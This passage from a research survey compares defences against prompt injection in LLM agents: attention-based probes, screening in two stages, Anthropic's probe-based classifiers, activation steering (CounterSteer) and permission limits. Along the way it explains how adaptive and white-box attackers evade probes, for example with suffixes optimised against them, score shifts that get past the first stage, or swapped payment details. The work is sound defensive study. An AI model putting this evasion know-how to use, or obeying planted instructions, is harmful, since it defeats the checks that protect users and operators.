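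The detector first finds the attention heads that react most reliably to a planted command. It compares 30 harmless sentences with the same sentences with a simple command added, and keeps a head if its attention to the original instruction falls by a wide margin. The clean average minus four standard deviations must exceed the attacked average plus four standard deviations. It then averages the selected heads' attention to the instruction and raises an alarm when the average is low. On two standard collections of single prompts, it improved AUROC by up to 10% over earlier detectors.

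BASIS builds on this idea. For each head, Qin and colleagues measure how much attention the last token of the input pays to the developer's instruction (I) and to the outside data (D), then compute

ρ = I/(I + D).

A value near 1 means the head attends mostly to the instruction, and a value near 0 means it attends mostly to the data. Both BASIS probes are linear classifiers on these ratios. On Qwen3-8B, the probe that detects injections uses only about ten heads, most of which shift attention towards the data during an attack. The probe that predicts whether the model will obey the injection typically uses 100 to 300 heads.

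On ordinary attacks, the presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on six models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It also scored 1.000 when trained on one type of attack and tested on another. The second probe then lets through many attacks that would fail anyway. In a sentiment-classification task, detectors that react to any injection blocked 86% to 100% of the attacks that Qwen3-8B would have resisted, while BASIS blocked 0% to 12.4%, depending on the developer's prompt.

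A probe that reads attention still has a flat boundary, so a fixed change in the ratios changes every score by the same amount. Each ratio must stay between 0 and 1, but this limit gives little protection because clean inputs also fall within it. The weight vectors of the two probes are nearly perpendicular, which would make it harder to fool both, but an attacker has to fool only one of them to get past BASIS.

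The obedience probe seems to be the easier target, since only attacks aimed at it got past BASIS in the adaptive tests described earlier. A planted instruction probably has to attract attention to control the reply, and attracting attention lowers the ratios. That would explain why evading a detector conflicts with controlling the model, but the tests cover only one model, one task and one developer prompt.

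The same reasoning suggests that attention detectors and activation probes might not fail on the same attacks. In Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiment, a suffix worked partly by drawing the model's attention to itself. A suffix in an injected document is part of the outside data, so any attention it takes from the developer's instruction lowers ρ and makes the text look more suspicious. A suffix could therefore hide an injection from a probe on the last activation while exposing it to BASIS. Testing this would require running both detectors on the same suffixes, then optimising new suffixes against both.

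Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, ran Attention Tracker on AgentDojo's agent tasks and found that it did little better than chance for most model families. They attribute this to long, structured tool outputs. If an attention head weighted all tokens equally, a 50-token request would receive half of the attention next to a 50-token text, but only 1% next to a 4,950-token tool output, even with no attack.

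Kawasaki and Lee also tried weighting each head by the difference between its average ratio under attack and on clean text, divided by the sum of the two variances. This version, AttnDA, did better than Attention Tracker on several agent benchmarks, but still performed poorly on AgentDojo when its training data came from elsewhere. The AgentDojo test had only 51 samples, so its exact performance there is uncertain.

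These results suggest that the perfect scores of BASIS may not carry over to agents. In Qin and colleagues' tests, Attention Tracker also had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. The four tasks were sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension, and they evidently lacked whatever makes detection difficult in agents. BASIS may cope with long tool outputs better than Attention Tracker does because it learns its weights, but AttnDA learns its weights too.

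### Reading during the response

A probe can also run after the model has started to answer. A planted instruction that controls the reply might then be easier to detect, because the model has begun to act on it. The drawback is that the system has to interrupt the answer before the agent carries out a tool call.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed such a probe for attacks in which someone writes the first words of the model's reply. A November 2026 note withdrew the experimental results because of errors in the evaluation code, leaving only the theoretical argument. According to that argument, a defence that compares one layer's activation with a benign reference will miss any attack whose activation lies inside that reference.

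This is true almost by definition, and it also applies to a probe that reads the response at a single layer. The argument does not establish whether text can produce such an activation while the attack still works. For prompt injection, the available evidence favours reading early, because the signal Dong and colleagues measured faded as the agent wrote its reply. However, their probes were for detecting exposure to an injection, and a probe trained to detect obedience to one might improve as the agent writes more of its reply.

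### The designs compared

| Design | What it changes | Evidence so far | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network on one activation | The effect of a shift varies by input | Lost as much to typos as a linear probe (David and colleagues) | The boundary does not bend around the attacks |
| Learned distances | The region that passes moves with the user's request | Two hand-written evasions failed (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | An attacker with the weights cannot shrink the distance and keep the injection working |
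| Fixed ending | Local disturbances fade before the probe reads | Typo loss fell from 12.0 to 0.6 points (David and colleagues) | Text chosen by an attacker fades as typos do |
| Average over tokens | Small edits count for little | Resisted local typos, but missed 99.1% of attacks in long texts (Kramár and colleagues) | The attacker changes few tokens and the text is short |
| Maximum or rolling means | One suspicious passage is enough | Found attacks in long texts, but missed over 40% of disguised ones (Kramár and colleagues) | Rewording cannot hide the planted instruction itself |
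| Attention ratios | The probe reads where the model looks | In one of four adaptive tests, 24% of attacks worked and got past BASIS; none did in the others (Qin and colleagues) | The results hold for agents with long tool outputs |
| Reading the response | The model has begun to act | No valid experimental results from Mitra | Obeying an injection leaves a visible trace before any harm is done |

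## Does it help to combine probes with other defences?

A second detector helps if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, both still miss 5%.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each detector misses a share p of attacks and φ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share p² + φp(1 − p). For p = 5%, this gives:

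| Correlation φ | Attacks that both miss | Share missed by the second, among those the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two detectors' misses almost triples the rate at which both miss the same attack, compared with independent misses. In the replay of the LLMail-Inject emails, the misses of the Phi-3 and Phi-4 versions of TaskTracker had a correlation of about 0.32.

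An adaptive attacker needs to find only one text that both detectors miss. If each new wording has an independent 0.25% chance of passing both, an attacker who tries 1,000 wordings has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes. An attacker who has the weights of both detectors can run this search in private. The joint miss rate on ordinary attacks is therefore a poor guide. A defender needs to know how often the second detector fails on texts designed to pass the first.

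### Screening in two stages

The benefit also depends on how the defender combines the detectors' results. If either detector can block a text, an attack must evade both, but a false alarm from either one blocks a harmless text. The slower detector must also run on every text. In the more common two-stage arrangement, a probe screens every text, a slower model checks only those the probe flags, and the system blocks a text only if both flag it.

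Suppose an agent reads a million tool outputs, 1% of which contain an attack. Each detector misses 5% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless texts, with independent errors:

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless texts blocked | Slow checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 500 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Both read everything, either can block | 25 | 19,701 | 1,000,000 |
| Two stages | 975 | 99 | 19,400 |

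If each check takes one second, the two-stage system needs about 5 hours of checking instead of 278. It also blocks very few harmless texts. But it misses more attacks than the probe alone, because the slower model wrongly clears some attacks that the probe flagged and never checks the ones the probe missed.

In the email example, the message with the planted line scores 2, so the probe sends it to the second stage. If added text lowers the score by 3, the message scores −1 and goes straight to the assistant. The slower model in the second stage might have recognised the planted line, but it never receives the message. A majority vote of the original Phi-3 probes caught only 0.21% of attacks with the main suffix, so even a perfect second stage behind those probes could not have stopped the other 99.79%.

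Operators can lower the probe's threshold, since a false alarm at the first stage only triggers a check by the slower model. The attacker must then push the score further down, but a strong enough shift will still evade the probe. Operators can also send a random sample of unflagged texts to the slower model. In the example above, a 1% sample would add about 9,800 checks and reach only about five of the 500 attacks that the probe missed. It would mainly show that the probe was missing attacks.

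### Probes in deployed systems

The most detailed account of a two-stage system with a probe is about jailbreaks, not injections. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic screens conversations for attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange.

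The paper compares four generations of the system. Its measure of robustness is the rate at which human testers found attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
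| Two stages, small model first | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The system with a probe uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving over the earlier two-stage system comes from replacing its first stage, a small language model that read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of that system's compute. The probe reuses activations that the main model computes anyway. It also sends less traffic to the second stage, about 5.5% instead of roughly 10%.

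The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and two in 226,000 on the single classifier, which is too few to show a real difference. Still, the saving did not visibly weaken the defence in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing on the final system. The paper does not report an attack that used the probe's weights.

Such an attack could affect both stages. When an exchange reaches the second stage, its final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Text that lowers the probe's score by 4 but still reaches the second stage would therefore lower the final score by 2.2.

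Kale and Vishwanath cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 as evidence that the company runs probes on tool outputs to detect prompt injection. The card for the previous model, Claude Opus 5, reports that without such safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time when the model reasoned before acting and 4.30% when it did not. The rates for the older Opus 4.8 were 31.5% and 17.8%, so changes to the model itself had already removed most of the risk in this test, leaving less for safeguards to prevent.

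Attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios when Anthropic's protections were in place, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The protections include both screening of incoming text and a layer that blocks dangerous actions, so the result does not show how much the screening contributes.

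### Detectors that read different evidence

Two detectors are more likely to make different mistakes if they take different inputs. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with the smaller classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers, even though all three had trained on similar data. The attackers were not targeting the probe, so the correlation might not stay low in an attack aimed at both detectors.

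A text filter differs from a probe even more, because it uses nothing from inside the language model. Kale and Vishwanath built a simple one from counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool output, giving less weight to words that are common everywhere. They trained it with matched negatives, like their probe. In applications that neither detector had seen in training, the median shares of successful attacks caught were:

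| Source of the threshold | Text filter | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Normal outputs from the training applications | 38% | 82% |
| Normal outputs from the new application | 87% | 74% |

The filter works better than the probe if the operator can first collect ordinary traffic from the new application, but much worse if the operator has to carry over an old threshold. The filter's scores fell so far in new applications that, at the default threshold, it flagged a median of 0% of plain-text attacks, compared with 58% for the probe.

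The filter also seems to depend heavily on the wording of AgentDojo's attack templates. In new applications, it ranked attacks in the marked block above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99. Without the block, the filter's AUROC fell to 0.78, while the probe's fell from 0.92 to 0.85. An attacker who can choose the words could probably evade this filter easily.

With local thresholds, the filter misses 13% of successful attacks and the probe misses 26%. Together they would miss about 3.4% if their errors were independent, or 13% if the probe missed everything the filter missed. These estimates are rough because the rates are medians over six models, and Kale and Vishwanath do not report how many attacks both detectors missed.

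Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests how well a combination might handle deliberate evasion. When they used a suffix that targeted only the probe, the probe caught 47.5% of attacks and the text classifier caught 60.0%. Together, the two would miss 21% of attacks if their errors were independent, and 40% at worst.

An attacker who knows about both the probe and the text classifier can optimise one text against both. If the classifier is a neural network that uses the same tokens, the geometry is the same as for two probes. Even if the gradients are perpendicular and the margins are equal, the change in the input embeddings needs to be only 1.41 times as long as the change needed to evade one detector. Combining detectors that use different evidence can therefore make the attack harder, but it does not rule out a shared adversarial direction.

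### Steering instead of detecting

A defence can also weaken injections without detecting them. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) subtracts a fixed vector from the activations of every token in every tool result, whether or not the result contains an attack. Because the method doesn't classify individual texts, an attacker has no classifier output to manipulate.

Russinovich's vector is the difference between a model's average activations on injections it follows and on those it resists. To pass a causal test, subtracting the vector must make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it must make the model follow more, without stopping the model from acting. The vectors for four of the five models passed both parts. The vector for Gemma-4-31B passed the first, but that model already followed every injection in the test, so adding the vector could not increase the number.

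One direction separated attacks from harmless text cleanly but failed the causal test, because attack success stayed at about 30% whether or not Russinovich steered along it. If a probe's normal vector likewise points along a direction that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, an attacker may be able to lower the probe's score without weakening the injection.

While the model reads its input, CounterSteer changes the activations at three layers. If u is the chosen direction with length 1 and k is the strength of the edit, each activation h becomes

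h′ = |h| · (h − ku)/|h − ku|.

The division and multiplication restore the activation's original length. For example, let u = (1, 0) and k = 3. The activation (3, 4) first becomes (0, 4) and then (0, 5), so it loses its component along u. The activation (0, 5), which has no such component, becomes about (−2.57, 4.29). The edit therefore also changes activations from harmless text, which can worsen the model's performance.

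Russinovich tested each model on the same 180 attacks from AgentDojo. The last column gives performance on ordinary tasks without an attack, relative to the undefended model:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Useful work kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
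| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The 94.4% figure for gpt-oss-20b comes from grading that treats different kinds of spaces and dashes as equivalent. Under the benchmark's original grading, it is 85.2%. In a separate comparison on the same model, CounterSteer let 9.1% of attacks succeed, and the agent kept 90.6% of its useful work. The text filter PIGuard let only 1.1% of attacks succeed, but the agent kept just 58.2% of its useful work. Prompt Guard 2, another text filter, did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks but let 20.5% of attacks succeed.

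Steering has some side effects that appear only when the model has to reason about the steered text. When Russinovich put test questions inside tool results, gpt-oss-20b solved maths problems as well as before, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points and its score for following formatting instructions fell by 15.2. Random vectors of the same size also reduced useful work, so much of the loss seems to come from disturbing the activations in any direction.

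The defence also worked fairly well against attacks that adapted to it. AutoDojo, an automated attacker that rewrites each injection after observing the defended agent's behaviour, succeeded in 67.3% of cases against undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5% with CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, the rates were 73.0% and 18.8%. The defence helped much less on Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate fell from 37.7% to 30.7%.

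A white-box attacker who knew the exact vector broke the defence on gpt-oss-20b in 2 of 52 cases. But the attacker's suffixes did no better than plain injections on the undefended model, so the attack may have been weak. Russinovich did not test text optimised to have only a small component along the vector, which would be the closest equivalent to evading a probe.

CounterSteer is weakest when the attacker keeps the agent's legitimate action and changes a detail, such as the account that receives a payment. At least one of the 24 wordings tried per case worked in 13 of 18 cases, compared with all 18 without the defence. Attacks that tried to trigger a separate action worked in only 3 of 18 cases.

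Probes help explain the difference. They could not predict from activations on the planted text whether the model would adopt the attacker's detail (AUROC 0.527), but they could once the model was writing that detail into its tool call (0.824 to 0.903). The model typically quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning before adopting it, and CounterSteer does not prevent this. Steering the model while it wrote did not help either.

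An exposure probe might still catch these attacks, because it only has to detect that the planted text is present. Russinovich does not test this combination, and the two defences could interfere. If a linear probe with weights w reads tokens after the edit, subtracting ku changes its score by −k(w·u), apart from the effect of rescaling. If w and u point in similar directions, the edit would lower the probe's score on every input and hide attacks from it. To avoid this, the operator would need to run the probe before the edit or retrain it on steered activations.

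CounterSteer does not steer text that users paste into their own messages, and it does not aim to stop injections when the user has told the agent to follow whatever a document says. On gpt-oss-20b, all the AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded against the defence were of the second kind.

### Limits on what the agent may do

Permissions can prevent harm even when every detector misses the attack. Suppose the email assistant can read messages and draft replies but can send mail only to addresses the user has approved. A planted instruction to forward an invoice to a stranger fails, even if the assistant tries to obey it. The check depends only on the address, so hiding the injection from a probe does not help the attacker bypass it.

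This works only if software outside the model enforces the limit. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic states in its documentation for managed agents that a model's behaviour is not a security control. The company advises operators to allow network access only to the destinations an agent needs and to review that list regularly. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can also run in an environment that restricts which files it can reach.

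According to Exame, an agent's permission to connect to a site covers everything it might do there, not just what the operator intended. An attacker could therefore try to send stolen data through an approved site. Asking the user to confirm each action is more precise, but Anthropic warns that frequent requests make people pay less attention to what they approve.

More specific rules can catch the altered details that CounterSteer often lets through. Russinovich suggests combining CounterSteer with ROPE, a system that accepts a value in a protected field only if it comes from the user or from a source the user named. If the user asks the agent to pay a friend and gives the account number, a different number in an unrelated email would fail this check.

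The rule does not help when the attacker controls the named source. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, the most successful attack added a false item to a bill the user had asked the agent to pay. The item contained no instruction for a probe to detect, and the amount came from a document the user had chosen. A spending limit could still cap the loss.
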